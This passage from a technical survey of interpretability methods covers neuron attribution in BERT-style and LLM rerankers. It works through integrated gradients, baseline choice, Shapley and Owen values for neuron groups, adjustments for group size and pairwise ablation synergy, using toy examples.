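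One can also split a neuron's score among regions of the input. Lundstrom and colleagues do this by restricting the sum in the conductance formula to one region. To avoid computing the compute-intensive derivatives, they change only that region slightly at each step and measure how the neuron's output changes. They tested the method on a photograph of two traffic lights, ranking the neurons of one layer by their conductance from the region around one light. After they removed the top 1%, the network's attributions moved to the other light and its confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions.

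In a ranker, the same method could split a neuron's score into a part that comes from the query and a part that comes from the passage. In 2026, Vast and colleagues used a different division, based on the position at which the component operates. The two divisions can give different results, because a neuron operating on a passage token may be responding to information from query words that attention has already moved there.

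### What the scores in one layer add up to

If the output depends on the input only through the neurons of one layer, their NIG scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). The argument for the completeness of IG also applies here, because it holds for a path of any shape.

The scores in each layer add up to this same total, so adding scores from different layers counts the same credit more than once. In the toy scorer, one can treat the ReLU as a neuron g in a second layer, with an activation of 1. NIG gives g a score of 1, because it adds 1 to the output. But h1 and h2 already share that same point as 2/3 and 1/3, so the scores of all four neurons add up to 3, although the whole score is only 2. One can still compare the scores of neurons in different layers, as Vast and colleagues do when they select the top 1% of the whole model, but the sum of the selected scores is not a share of the output.

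In the toy scorer, h3 bypasses the second layer, so g accounts for only 1 of the 2 points. BERT has such a bypass around every feed-forward step, so the scores of a layer's 3,072 feed-forward neurons do not generally add up to the full change in the output. To equal the full change, the sum must also include the scores of the coordinates of the vector that bypasses those neurons.

### Neurons move along curved paths

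The embeddings move in a straight line, but attention, GELU and layer normalisation make the activations follow curved paths. Suppose two neurons have activations h1 = t and h2 = t² a fraction t of the way along the path, and the output is their product. The gradient for h1 is h2 = t², and h1 changes at a rate of 1, so its NIG score is the integral of t², which is 1/3. The gradient for h2 is h1 = t, and h2 changes at a rate of 2t, so its score is the integral of 2t², which is 2/3. A straight path in the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each neuron 1/2, and so does the Shapley value. NIG gives h2 more credit because more of its change happens late in the path, when h1 is already high.

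A curved path can also turn back on itself. If h2 were 4t(1 − t), it would rise to 1 halfway along the path and return to 0 at the end. The output h1·h2 is then 0 at both ends, and both Shapley values are 0, but NIG gives h1 a score of 2/3 and h2 a score of −2/3. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that hidden neurons may follow such paths, and they take this as a sign that path methods whose paths turn back can be useful. The uniqueness theorems for IG concern straight paths, so they do not automatically apply to NIG scores. If all the neurons in a layer change in proportion to one another, the path stays straight. With h1 = h2 = t², for example, only the speed along the path varies, and both scores are 1/2.

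NIG can therefore differ from the Shapley value of the same neurons both because IG can differ from the Shapley value even on a straight path and because the activations follow a curved path. To avoid the curvature, one can interpolate a layer's activations directly, as h′ + t(h − h′), and run only the rest of the network. This gives exactly the IG formula for that layer. It is the better-founded choice for approximating Shapley values because Owen's formula for the Shapley value also raises all the neurons at the same rate.

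It takes more computation, however, because each layer needs its own set of runs. With 100 steps, BERT-base needs 1,200 runs instead of 100, although most of them can skip the early layers. Its intermediate activations may also be combinations that no input could produce, whereas NIG's come from some set of embeddings, though not necessarily those of a real text.

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) interpolated activations in this way, with 20 steps, to find neurons that help language models choose true answers. They write the path for a single neuron, but the meaning of its score depends on whether the rest of the layer moves too. If the other neurons stay at their actual values, integrating the gradient gives exactly the change in output from ablating that one neuron. For the toy scorer, this would give the same scores as the removal test, which add up to 3. Completeness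 holds only if the whole layer moves together.

Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (*LIG*; Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses a separate straight path for each module of BERT-base. One path varies the inputs to the attention step, and another varies the outputs of the attention heads before they enter the rest of the layer. The method explains how far a module's output vector moves from its baseline position, so the scores measure how much a token or a head contributes to another token's next representation. To score neurons for relevance, one would have to replace this distance with the ranker's output.

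They tested whether the separate attributions, multiplied along each route through a head, matched IG applied to the whole layer. On 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, the smallest average distance between the two sets of normalised contributions was 0.214 for one choice of whole-layer baseline. The match depended mostly on the baseline for the attention step, while switching between the two leading baselines for the second module changed the distance by at most about 0.001. Using a separate path for every module therefore requires choosing a baseline for each one.

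### Choosing a baseline text

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, but there is no obvious counterpart for a query and a passage. Ideally, the model should rate the baseline as equally likely to be relevant and non-relevant. In 2024, Vast and colleagues tested several candidates on 1,000 inputs from MS MARCO, the collection of web-search queries and passages used to train MonoBERT. For each one, they measured the average gap between the model's probabilities for "relevant" and "non-relevant":

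| Input | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1 |
| All tokens replaced by padding | 0.21 |
| All embeddings replaced by zeros | 0.67 |
| Query tokens replaced by padding | 1 |
| Query embeddings replaced by zeros | 1 |

They chose to replace all tokens with padding, which brought the gap between the two probabilities closest to zero. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, a gap of 0.21 means that the padded text still had an average probability of relevance of about 0.6. The neurons' scores therefore add up to only about 0.4, the change from this baseline. With zero vectors, the change would be less than 0.17. Replacing only the query would leave almost no change, so the positive and negative scores would have to nearly cancel out.

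When Vast and colleagues repeated their analysis with zero vectors as the baseline, the results were broadly similar, but ablating the highest-scoring neurons had a weaker effect, and more of the important neurons were in the middle layers and fewer were in the last two. In 2026 they again interpolated from the embeddings of padding tokens.

IG scores can also be averaged over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. For a ranker, the baselines might pair the same query with randomly chosen passages, and the scores would then measure what makes this passage score higher than a typical one. A comparison with Shapley values is fair only if both methods use the same baseline. If IG uses a padded text as its baseline, the Shapley computation has to set each "absent" neuron to its activation on that text.

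### Probability, logit or the difference between two passages

The next choice is which output to explain. If it is the probability of relevance, most of the credit goes to changes early in the path. For example, if the logit rises steadily from 0 to 6, the first third of the path accounts for a third of the rise in the logit but 77% of the rise in probability, because the sigmoid flattens out after a logit of about 2. A neuron that becomes active late can look unimportant on the probability scale even if it adds a lot to the logit.

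Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this saturation in a handwritten-digit classifier by using the outputs before the final softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities. They also subtracted the mean over all the digits, because a neuron that raises every digit's output equally has no effect on the probabilities. A similar correction makes sense for MonoBERT, which has one output for "relevant" and one for "non-relevant". Only the difference between these two outputs affects the probability, so it is the natural logit to explain.

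But the logit still gives credit to neurons that raise every passage's score equally. In 2026, Vast and colleagues dealt with this by working with triplets of a query, a relevant passage and a non-relevant passage. Let z₊(t) and z₋(t) be the logits of the two passages when both inputs have moved a fraction t of the way from their baselines. The triplet formula is

$$\mathrm{NIG}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\sigma\big(z_+(t)-z_-(t)\big)}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{dt}\,dt$$

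where σ is the sigmoid. The network processes each passage separately, so the neuron has one activation for each, and applying the chain rule to both gives

$$\mathrm{NIG}_j=\int_0^1\sigma'(z_+-z_-)\left[\frac{\partial z_+}{\partial y_j^+}\frac{dy_j^+}{dt}-\frac{\partial z_-}{\partial y_j^-}\frac{dy_j^-}{dt}\right]dt$$

A neuron that contributes equally to both logits throughout the path gets a score of zero. If the two baselines have the same logit, the sigmoid starts at 0.5. With final logits of 4 and 1, it ends at σ(3) = 0.95, leaving 0.45 to divide among the neurons. Final logits of 9 and 6 would leave the same amount because their difference is also 3. The formula is closely related to InfoNCE, a training loss that pushes the scores of relevant passages above those of non-relevant ones. The formula produces one set of important neurons for each dataset, whereas the 2024 method produced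 separate sets for relevant and non-relevant passages.

The sigmoid limits the total for any triplet that the model orders correctly to 0.5, so a few pairs with huge differences in score cannot dominate the average. But it brings saturation back. σ′ is 0.25 when the logits are equal and 0.05 when they differ by 3, so contributions that widen an existing lead get little weight. Without the sigmoid, a neuron's score would be its score for the relevant passage minus its score for the non-relevant one. Li and colleagues use this simpler kind of contrast, subtracting a neuron's score for the false answer's probability from its score for the true answer's.

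### Explaining the whole ranking with RankSHAP

A triplet covers only two passages, and IG cannot explain nDCG@10, which depends on the order of the whole list. Shapley values can, and *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses them to explain rankings in terms of input features. Its value function assigns each set of features the nDCG of the ranking that the model produces when those features keep their actual values and the rest are set to their averages over the dataset.

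The same calculation works for neurons. Suppose the only relevant passage is in second place, and it moves up to first only if two neurons are both on. Turning both on raises the nDCG from 0.63 to 1, so each neuron has a Shapley value of 0.18.

Chowdhury and colleagues require that a ranking measure not fall when a document's relevance grade rises, or when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. nDCG can violate the first condition, although they count it among the measures that satisfy both. If only the first-place document is relevant, nDCG is 1. If the tenth-place document then becomes equally relevant, nDCG falls to 0.79, because the DCG of the best possible order rises more than that of the actual order. This does not undermine the attributions, since the grades stay fixed while the features vary.

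RankSHAP avoids the exact Shapley calculation by using KernelSHAP, which evaluates some of the possible feature sets and fits a weighted additive model to the results. The paper reports that, on rerankers based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2, RankSHAP beat the best competing method by 26% on its measure of fidelity. When human relevance grades are missing, the paper suggests using the ranker's own scores. The full model's order then has an nDCG of 1 by definition, so the attributions explain how the features reproduce that order, not how good it is.

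### How many steps are enough

For differentiable outputs, the remaining technical choice is the number of steps, which affects the approximation error. In the toy scorer, with 10 steps and gradients taken at the midpoints t = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, only the last three points lie beyond the threshold at t = 2/3. The average gradient for h1 and h2 is therefore 0.3 instead of 1/3, and their scores are 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1, the ReLU term's actual value.

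If the gradients are taken at the end of each step, as in the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, four points fall beyond the threshold and the term is credited with 1.2. With 100 steps, midpoints give 0.99 and endpoints give 1.02. Adding steps does not always reduce the error. Twelve midpoint steps give exactly 1, because the threshold falls on the boundary between two steps.

Completeness provides a check on the approximation, because the scores should add up to the total change in the model's output. In the toy scorer with 10 midpoint steps, they add up to 1.9 instead of 2. In BERT, this check works only on the embeddings or on a layer together with its bypass, because the scores of a layer's feed-forward neurons alone would not add up to the total even with infinitely many steps. The sum can also match when individual neurons' scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel out.

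Vast and colleagues (2024) used 100 steps and checked that this kept the error small. Suzuki and colleagues typically used 32. More steps don't necessarily make the scores better at predicting the effects of ablation. Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them to their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the sum of their scores. In the digit classifier's first layer, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 nearly doubled the running time, but the mean error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100. Multiplying the final gradient by the change in activation, without using a path, gave a mean error of 457.3. Discretisation was evidently not the main source of error there, although Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere.

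The placement of the steps can matter more than their number. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, argue that gradients from stretches where the output barely changes explain the decision poorly, so they concentrate on the part of the path where the logit rises quickly. Vast and colleagues adopted their sampling algorithm in 2026. If the toy scorer has two steps before the threshold and eight after it, weighting each gradient by the length of its step gives the ReLU term exactly 1, whereas weighting all ten equally gives it 2.4, which is no longer an estimate of IG. The NIG sum avoids this problem because it multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over the step, which is smaller for shorter steps.

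Sampling the flat stretches sparsely is risky because a flat output means only that the neurons' contributions add up to zero. Two neurons that push the output strongly in opposite directions could both have large scores there.

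## Scoring groups of neurons of different sizes

Researchers may want a score for a whole layer, an attention head or any other set of neurons that seem to work together. The simplest way is to add up the neurons' scores, which gives their combined share of the output. Another is to treat the group as a single player, with all its neurons switched on or off together, and compute its Shapley value. This gives the group's share when the output is split between groups, however many neurons each contains. A third option is to ablate the group and measure how far the output drops, which shows how much the complete network depends on it.

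### Three scores for the same group

Suppose the output is h1·h2·h3, the baseline is zero, all three activations are 1, and the group consists of h1 and h2. A neuron adds 1 to the output if it is the last of the three to switch on, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the sum for the group is 2/3.

If h1 and h2 form one player, only two players remain. The group adds 1 when it joins after h3 and 0 when it joins first, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Ablating the group lowers the output from 1 to 0.

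| Method | h1 and h2 | h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Group as one player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of IG scores | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second and third rows are closely related. With only two players, a group G and the rest of the network, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_G=\tfrac12\big[v(G)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus G)\big]$$

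The first bracket is the group's effect on its own, and the second is the ablation drop. For the product they are 0 and 1, which average to 1/2. Chen and colleagues give the same formula for a group of two features and a third feature on its own. They also describe the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977. It divides the group's result among its members by repeating the Shapley calculation among them for each combination of the other groups. Here h1 and h2 get 1/4 each, less than the 1/3 they get as separate players.

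For IG, the gradient for each neuron is the product of the other two activations, which is t² along the path. This averages to 1/3, so the scores of h1 and h2 sum to 2/3. If a single variable s sets both h1 and h2, the output is s²·h3. Its derivative with respect to s is 2s·h3, or 2t² along the path, which also integrates to 2/3.

The two calculations agree for any differentiable function because, by the chain rule, the slope for the shared dial is the sum of the members' gradients, each multiplied by the change in that member's activation. A group's IG score is therefore the same whether we score its members separately, in subgroups or all at once. The Aumann-Shapley value has the same property. Stiller and colleagues compute the value of a region of space by integrating a density over it, so the values of separate regions add up.

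Summed IG scores can approximate the sum of the neurons' Shapley values, but not the Shapley value of the group as one player. The product is multilinear, so IG gives every neuron's Shapley value exactly, but the group's summed score is still 2/3 rather than 1/2. Using more steps along the path will not remove this difference. If everything outside the group, here h3, stays at its actual value, integrating the gradients gives the ablation drop instead, as it does for a single neuron.

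Summing also requires all the members to be in the same layer, because adding scores from different layers counts the same credit more than once. The other two methods can handle groups that span several layers.

### Why pairwise interactions do not separate the methods

Splitting the value function into Harsanyi dividends, one for each set of neurons, shows where the gap between 2/3 and 1/2 comes from. A set's dividend is the value of its members together minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. In the toy scorer, the pair of h1 and h2 has a dividend of 1, h3 alone has a dividend of 1, and all other dividends are zero. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set.

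A group can be scored by summing its neurons' Shapley values or by treating the group as one player. Both methods give the group the full dividend of any single neuron in it and of any pair of neurons that are both in it. If only one neuron of a pair is in the group, both methods give the group half of the pair's dividend. Summing gives it that neuron's half, and treating the group as one player splits the dividend equally between the group and the outside neuron.

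The methods can differ only when a dividend depends on at least two neurons in the same group and at least one outside it. For the product, the whole output is the dividend of the triple. Summing gives the group two-thirds of the output, while treating the group as one player gives it half. A group of many neurons gets a larger fraction under summing here because each member's share is counted separately.

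Redundancy can produce the same gap, so the gap is not necessarily a sign of synergy. Suppose the output is 1 as soon as any of the three neurons is on, as with 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)(1 − h3). The neuron that comes first now adds 1 and the later ones add nothing. By the same reasoning as before, the group's sum is 2/3 and its value as one player is 1/2. Ablation does distinguish the two networks, because removing h1 and h2 reduces the product to 0 but doesn't change the redundant network's output while h3 is on.

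*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) gives conditions under which the two methods agree for input features. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. The paper requires independence because its value function averages over the likely values of the missing features, given the features that are present. With a fixed baseline, the first condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the methods still agree when neurons in different groups interact only in pairs. A transformer is unlikely to meet even this weaker condition, because GELU and the attention weights can create interactions among any number of neurons.

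### How grouping the other neurons changes a score

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum. In their view, a group's proper Shapley value is the one it has as a player among other groups. The sum also takes longer to compute, since reducing 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of sets by a factor of more than 10¹³. They suggest grouping features that have similar meanings or depend strongly on one another, because credit for dependent features is otherwise spread over many small scores. Neurons could be grouped in similar ways, for instance by layer or by whether their activations rise and fall together.

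Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They study data valuation, where the players are training examples, grouped by owner, and the value function is the performance of the trained model. If each group counts as one player, an owner can often gain by splitting a dataset among several subsidiaries. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack.

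A product of four neurons, all at 1, shows the effect. If h1 and h2 form one player and h3 and h4 form another, each pair scores 1/2. If h3 and h4 are instead separate players, each of the three players scores 1/3. The total for h3 and h4 rises to 2/3 and the score of h1 and h2 falls to 1/3, although the network is the same. The individual Shapley values of h1 and h2 sum to 1/2 in both cases.

Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if the expected performance U(s) with s training examples satisfies

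$$U(s+3)-3U(s+2)+3U(s+1)-U(s)>0$$

This often holds when performance improves quickly at first and then levels off. The expression is a third-order difference, so it is zero for any quadratic function of s. If neurons interacted only in pairs, expected performance would be quadratic in s and splitting would bring no gain on average.

To rule out the attack, they add an axiom called faithfulness, which requires a group's score to stay the same however the players outside it are grouped. They prove that the sum of the members' Shapley values is the only group score that satisfies this axiom together with versions of the four Shapley axioms. When every player is its own group, the other axioms force the ordinary Shapley values. If the members of one group then merge while everyone else stays single, faithfulness keeps the other players' values the same. By efficiency, the group gets the rest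 of the total, which is the sum of its members' values.

Neurons have no owners who could profit from splitting up, so the original worry does not apply. However, the person analysing the network has to choose a grouping, and few groupings are obviously right. If two studies score the same group as one player, but one divides the rest of the network into layers and the other divides it into heads and neurons, their scores may not be comparable. This is a reason to use the sum when comparing studies. Treating groups as players makes more sense when there are a few natural blocks, such as the 12 layers of BERT-base, and the aim is to divide the output among those blocks.

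Lee and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's sum without estimating each member's value. They rewrite the sum as a share of the total proportional to the number of neurons in the group, plus a correction for each possible size of the active set. In the toy scorer, h1 and h2 are two of the three neurons, so their share of the 2 points is 4/3. Among sets of one, only h3 raises the score, which gives a correction of −1/3. The correction for sets of two is zero, so the group gets 1, which is the correct sum.

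For large sets, the correction depends mainly on how the output changes when one member of the group replaces one outsider, and a modest number of random samples is enough to estimate this. The number of evaluations then grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. For a group that makes up a fixed share of the players, estimating the values separately and adding them up would require a number of evaluations that grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

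This rewriting of the sum is also valid for neurons, but the accuracy guarantee may not hold for them. The guarantee assumes that any one player matters less as the active set grows. This is plausible for training examples, but a single neuron that controls a threshold could change the output sharply even with 30,000 others active.

### Changing coordinates inside a group

Some groups of neurons have no natural coordinates, and their score should not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Chen and colleagues studied this question for credit scoring, using a model that predicts default from the number of payments less than three months late (x1), the number more than three months late (x2), and income (x3). The output is σ(x1 + 2x2 + x3 − 10). For a client with values 0, 40 and 20, either x2 or x3 alone brings the output close to 1, so the two late-payment features have a summed Shapley value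 of about 1/2.

A bank could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. The values would then be 40, 40 and 20, and any one of the three features would be enough. The sum of the group's Shapley values rises to about 2/3, although the client and the predictions are the same. (Chen and colleagues print the new values as 20, 20 and 20, which does not affect the result.) IG gives the group 0.8 in both versions. Chen and colleagues prove that an invertible linear change of coordinates inside the group, with or without a shift of the zero point, never changes the group's IG score. It also doesn't change the Shapley value of the group as one player, which depends only on the baseline and actual values of the whole group.

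The result is useful for the vectors inside attention heads, which have 64 coordinates in BERT-base and whose axes are arbitrary. Changing the axes can change the IG score of each coordinate, but not the sum over all 64. It can, however, change the sum of their Shapley values.

A group's IG score can still change when the change of coordinates is nonlinear. In another example from Chen and colleagues, replacing a company's retained earnings with their ratio to its assets lowers the group's IG score from 0.58 to 0.49. The straight path in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, so IG integrates along a different path. NIG avoids this problem for hidden neurons because the input embeddings determine the path, regardless of the coordinates used for the neurons. By the chain rule, a group's NIG sum is then the same in any smooth coordinates.

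Chen and colleagues nevertheless prefer Shapley values that treat each group as one player, mainly because adding up the scores of individual features can give a group a lower score when one of its features increases. Suppose the output is σ(10h1 + 10h2 − 10h3 − 10) and all three activations are 2. If h1 rises to 4, the summed Shapley value of h1 and h2 falls from 1.33 to 1.17, and their summed IG score falls from 2 to 1.5. The output barely changes because it was already close to 1. But h3 now suppresses it less, so h3's negative score moves closer to 0, and the summed score of h1 and h2 has to fall to keep the total the same. When h1 and h2 are treated as one player, their Shapley value is about 1 in both cases.

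They found a similar reversal in a model trained on real credit data. When one of a client's payments became 60 days late instead of 30, IG and summed Shapley values gave late payments a lower score, but the Owen value did not.

In credit scoring this is clearly wrong, because everyone agrees that a later payment means more risk. The objection is weaker for a ranking model, where nobody knows in advance that a more active neuron should raise the score. Explaining the logit also removes the problem in the example with h1, h2 and h3, because the logit is linear and the group's score on that scale rises from 40 to 60.

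### Adjusting for size

Suppose group A contains 100 neurons with a score of 0.01 each, and group B contains two with a score of 0.4 each. A has the larger sum, 1.0 against 0.8, but B's mean is 40 times larger. The sum is the right measure for finding which group accounts for more of the output, and the mean for finding where to look for neurons that matter individually. However, the mean depends heavily on which neurons are included in the group. Adding 98 inactive neurons to B would lower its mean to 0.008, below A's, without changing anything in the network.

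Positive and negative scores also cancel out in sums and means. Group C has five neurons at 0.2 and five at −0.2, so its sum and mean are both zero. Its sum of absolute values is 2.0, the highest of the three groups. But absolute sums are not shares of the output, and they accumulate noise. If the 3,072 feed-forward neurons of a layer all had meaningless scores of 0.001 with random signs, their sum would typically be about ±0.06, while their absolute sum would be 3.07.

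Comparing a group with random groups of the same size shows whether its score is unusual. Suppose the neurons in the layer have a mean score of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The summed scores of random groups of 100 neurons then have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of random pairs have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

| Group | Sum | Mean | Absolute sum | Standard deviations above random groups |
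|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 neurons at 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B: 2 neurons at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.3 |
| C: 5 at 0.2, 5 at −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

This comparison still depends partly on group size, because among groups whose mean exceeds the layer's average by the same amount, the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the group's size. If a few neurons have very large scores, it is also safer to report the percentage of random groups that score lower.

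In their 2024 ablation tests, Vast and colleagues compared each group with random groups that had the same number of neurons from the same layers, and averaged the results over 50 draws. Matching the layers matters because neurons close to the output may typically have a different effect from those in the first layer. Removing random groups changed nDCG@10 by less than 1% on average, even when the groups made up 1% of the network. Some of the groups they chose by NIG score caused much larger drops, which size alone therefore cannot explain.

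However, they report only one random baseline for each percentage, although they selected groups in ten different ways. Some of these groups contain only the neurons that rank in the top 1% on every dataset, which may be far fewer than 1% of the network's neurons. If ablating such a group causes only a small drop, that could just be because the group is small.

Comparing a group with random groups can also be circular, because a group picked for its high scores will beat random groups on those same scores by construction. Vast and colleagues avoided this by ablating the groups and comparing the effects on queries that they had not used to compute the scores.

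Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, build an adjustment for size into the gradient calculation. They scored words and phrases in sentiment classifiers, using a sentence's parse tree to decide which groups were meaningful. For each group S, they integrate the slope of the output in the direction in which the group moves, with that direction scaled to length 1. This is the same as dividing the group's summed IG score by the length of its change:

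$$\mathrm{IDG}(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-h_i')^2}}$$

If k neurons all change by 1, the divisor is √k, which puts the result between a sum and a mean. A would get 0.1 and B would get 0.57. But the adjustment depends on the scale of the activations. If a neuron's activations were twice as large and its outgoing weights half as large, the network would compute the same output, but the neuron's score would be half as large. Activations can have different scales in different layers, so this is a serious drawback for comparing neurons. The adjusted score is also undefined for a hidden neuron whose activation moves away from its baseline and returns to it, because the divisor is zero even if the neuron's NIG score is not.

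Sikdar and colleagues then take absolute values, rescale them to sum to 1 over all the meaningful groups, and call the results dividends. A group's final value is its own dividend plus the dividends of all the meaningful groups inside it. For h1·h2·h3, the pair h1 and h2 has a value of 0.56 if the meaningful groups are the single neurons, that pair, and the full set.

Unlike Harsanyi's dividends, these can be positive even when the neurons don't interact. For h1 + h2 with both activations at 1, each neuron has an unscaled score of 1 and the pair has a score of 1.41. The final value is never negative and never falls when a group grows. Sikdar and colleagues consider this desirable because a player that would do harm can always choose to do nothing. Neurons can't choose to do nothing, and one that lowers the scores of irrelevant passages may be essential to a good ranking. Since adding neurons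 can't lower the value, comparing nested groups does not show whether the extra neurons help.

### A neuron is already a group

In a ranking model, even a single neuron's score is usually a group score, because it sums the contributions of the neuron's activations, one for each token. If each activation contributed 0.001, the neuron's score would be 0.1 for an input of 100 tokens and 0.4 for an input of 400.

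The difference between summing scores and treating a group as one player also applies to individual neurons, because ablating a neuron switches it off at every token at once, whereas its NIG score adds up contributions from each token. Suppose the output is the product of one neuron's activations at two tokens and another neuron's activation at one token, all equal to 1. This is the three-way product again, with the first neuron's two activations as the group. The first neuron's NIG score on a straight path is 2/3, its Shapley value as one player is 1/2, and ablating it lowers the output by 1.

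Within one query-passage pair, all the feed-forward neurons cover the same tokens, so their sums are comparable. Scores are harder to compare across datasets. Completeness prevents the scores in a layer from all growing with passage length, but neurons active at most tokens may still score higher on long passages, offset by negative scores elsewhere. When Vast and colleagues average a neuron's scores over several datasets, the datasets with larger scores count for more. Taking the neurons in the top 1% on every dataset avoids this, because it uses only the ranking within each dataset.

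Length also matters when Vast and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's score by the part of the input the neuron operates on. A passage may have hundreds of tokens, while the classification token and each separator are single tokens, so we would expect a high total for the passage. Comparing single tokens is more informative. In the two MonoBERT models they studied, the feed-forward neurons had important effects at the classification token but not at the separators, and size cannot explain that difference.

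In the same study, the difference in group size could also affect the comparison between attention heads and feed-forward neurons. A head has one attention weight for every pair of tokens, so at 512 tokens its score adds up 262,144 terms, against 512 for a feed-forward neuron. Relative to their numbers, heads appeared among the highest-scoring components more often than feed-forward neurons. Attention may well be more important, but some of the difference could come from adding up more terms. One way to check would be to score random groups of feed-forward neurons with a similar number of terms.

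A group can also span several passages. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) does this for input features with two methods, GroupShapley and GroupIG. Both measure how much the model's predictions differ between two samples of data, then divide that difference among groups that can combine several features and several data points. GroupShapley replaces each group's values with those of its counterpart in the reference sample, while GroupIG moves the whole reference sample to the target sample in a straight line.

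In one of their examples, the output is xz + y + z, and each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both samples, but in different combinations, so the average prediction falls from 8.67 to 7.67. If the rows are paired in the order printed, both methods give −0.5 to x, −0.5 to z and 0 to y. A similar calculation could show which neurons account for a shift in a ranker's scores between web searches and medical ones. The result would depend on how passages in one collection are paired with those in the other, and two unrelated collections have no natural pairing.

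## Finding neuron groups by their joint effect

The scores so far apply to groups that someone has already chosen. One way to choose a group is to rank all the neurons by their individual scores and take the highest, but this can leave out neurons that matter only together. Suppose two neurons each add 0.4 to the output by themselves, and three others together add 1, but only when all three are on. The Shapley value gives each of the three 1/3, so they rank below the other two. If we keep only three neurons, the three highest-ranked give an output of 0.8, whereas the trio gives 1.

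The same thing happens if the three neurons are backups for one another, so any one of them is enough to add 1. Each again has a Shapley value of 1/3. Ablating the top three neurons on the list lowers the output by 0.8, but ablating the three backups lowers it by 1. With 100 backups instead of three, each would score only 0.01.

Individual scores also don't show which neurons work together. The toy scorer's Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 would be the same if h1 and h2 each added 1/2 independently.

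*Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance* (2022) uses an information measure to test whether a group's activations are mainly redundant or mainly synergistic. In a trained classifier, redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) looked for synergistic groups in rerankers by estimating the effects of ablation. Their study draws on the theory of hedonic games, which describes the groups players would form if each cared only about who else was in its group. It uses neither Shapley values nor IG, although three of its four authors had developed RankSHAP.

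### Rerankers with small weight updates

The study covers three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which Chowdhury and colleagues turned into rerankers using LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a trainable update:

$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB^{\top}$$

A and B are narrow matrices with r columns each, and α is a scaling factor. In this study r is 8. A 14,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 56 million entries, but its update needs only 144,000 trainable numbers.

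They applied the updates only to the feed-forward networks in layers 7 to 14. Chowdhury's research statement *Reverse-Engineering LLMs* (2025) explains that earlier experiments had suggested the middle feed-forward layers were especially important for ranking, and that even updates with r = 1 captured most of the performance. Fine-tuning raised nDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC web-search queries from 0.18 to about 0.75 for all three models.

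In models built like LLaMA 3, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two signals:

$$g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot h)\,(w^{\text{up}}_i\cdot h)$$

Here h is the token's vector and SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) is another smooth function similar to ReLU. As in BERT, the layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. Chowdhury and colleagues ablate a neuron by resetting its weights to their pre-fine-tuning values.

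### Pairwise ablation synergy

For two neurons i and j, they compare the full score with the scores after removing either neuron and after removing both:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \ell - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell_{-ij}$$

The pairwise ablation synergy is the average of this quantity over many inputs. In the toy scorer, with zero as the reference, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for h1 and h2. For h1 and h3, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because their contributions add up. For max(h1, h2) with both activations at 1, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Positive values indicate synergy, and negative values indicate redundancy.

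Chowdhury and colleagues say a positive value means that removing both neurons changes the score by more than the two separate removals combined. For neurons that raise the score, the formula implies that removing both changes it by less. In the toy scorer, the separate drops add up to 2, while the joint drop is 1. Redundant neurons, by contrast, have a larger effect when removed together.

A search for high values therefore finds neurons that depend on each other and misses backups. It can't detect a set of three backups at all, because removing any two of them leaves the output unchanged, so every pair gets a value of 0. Averaging over inputs can also hide a pair that is synergistic for some passages and redundant for others.

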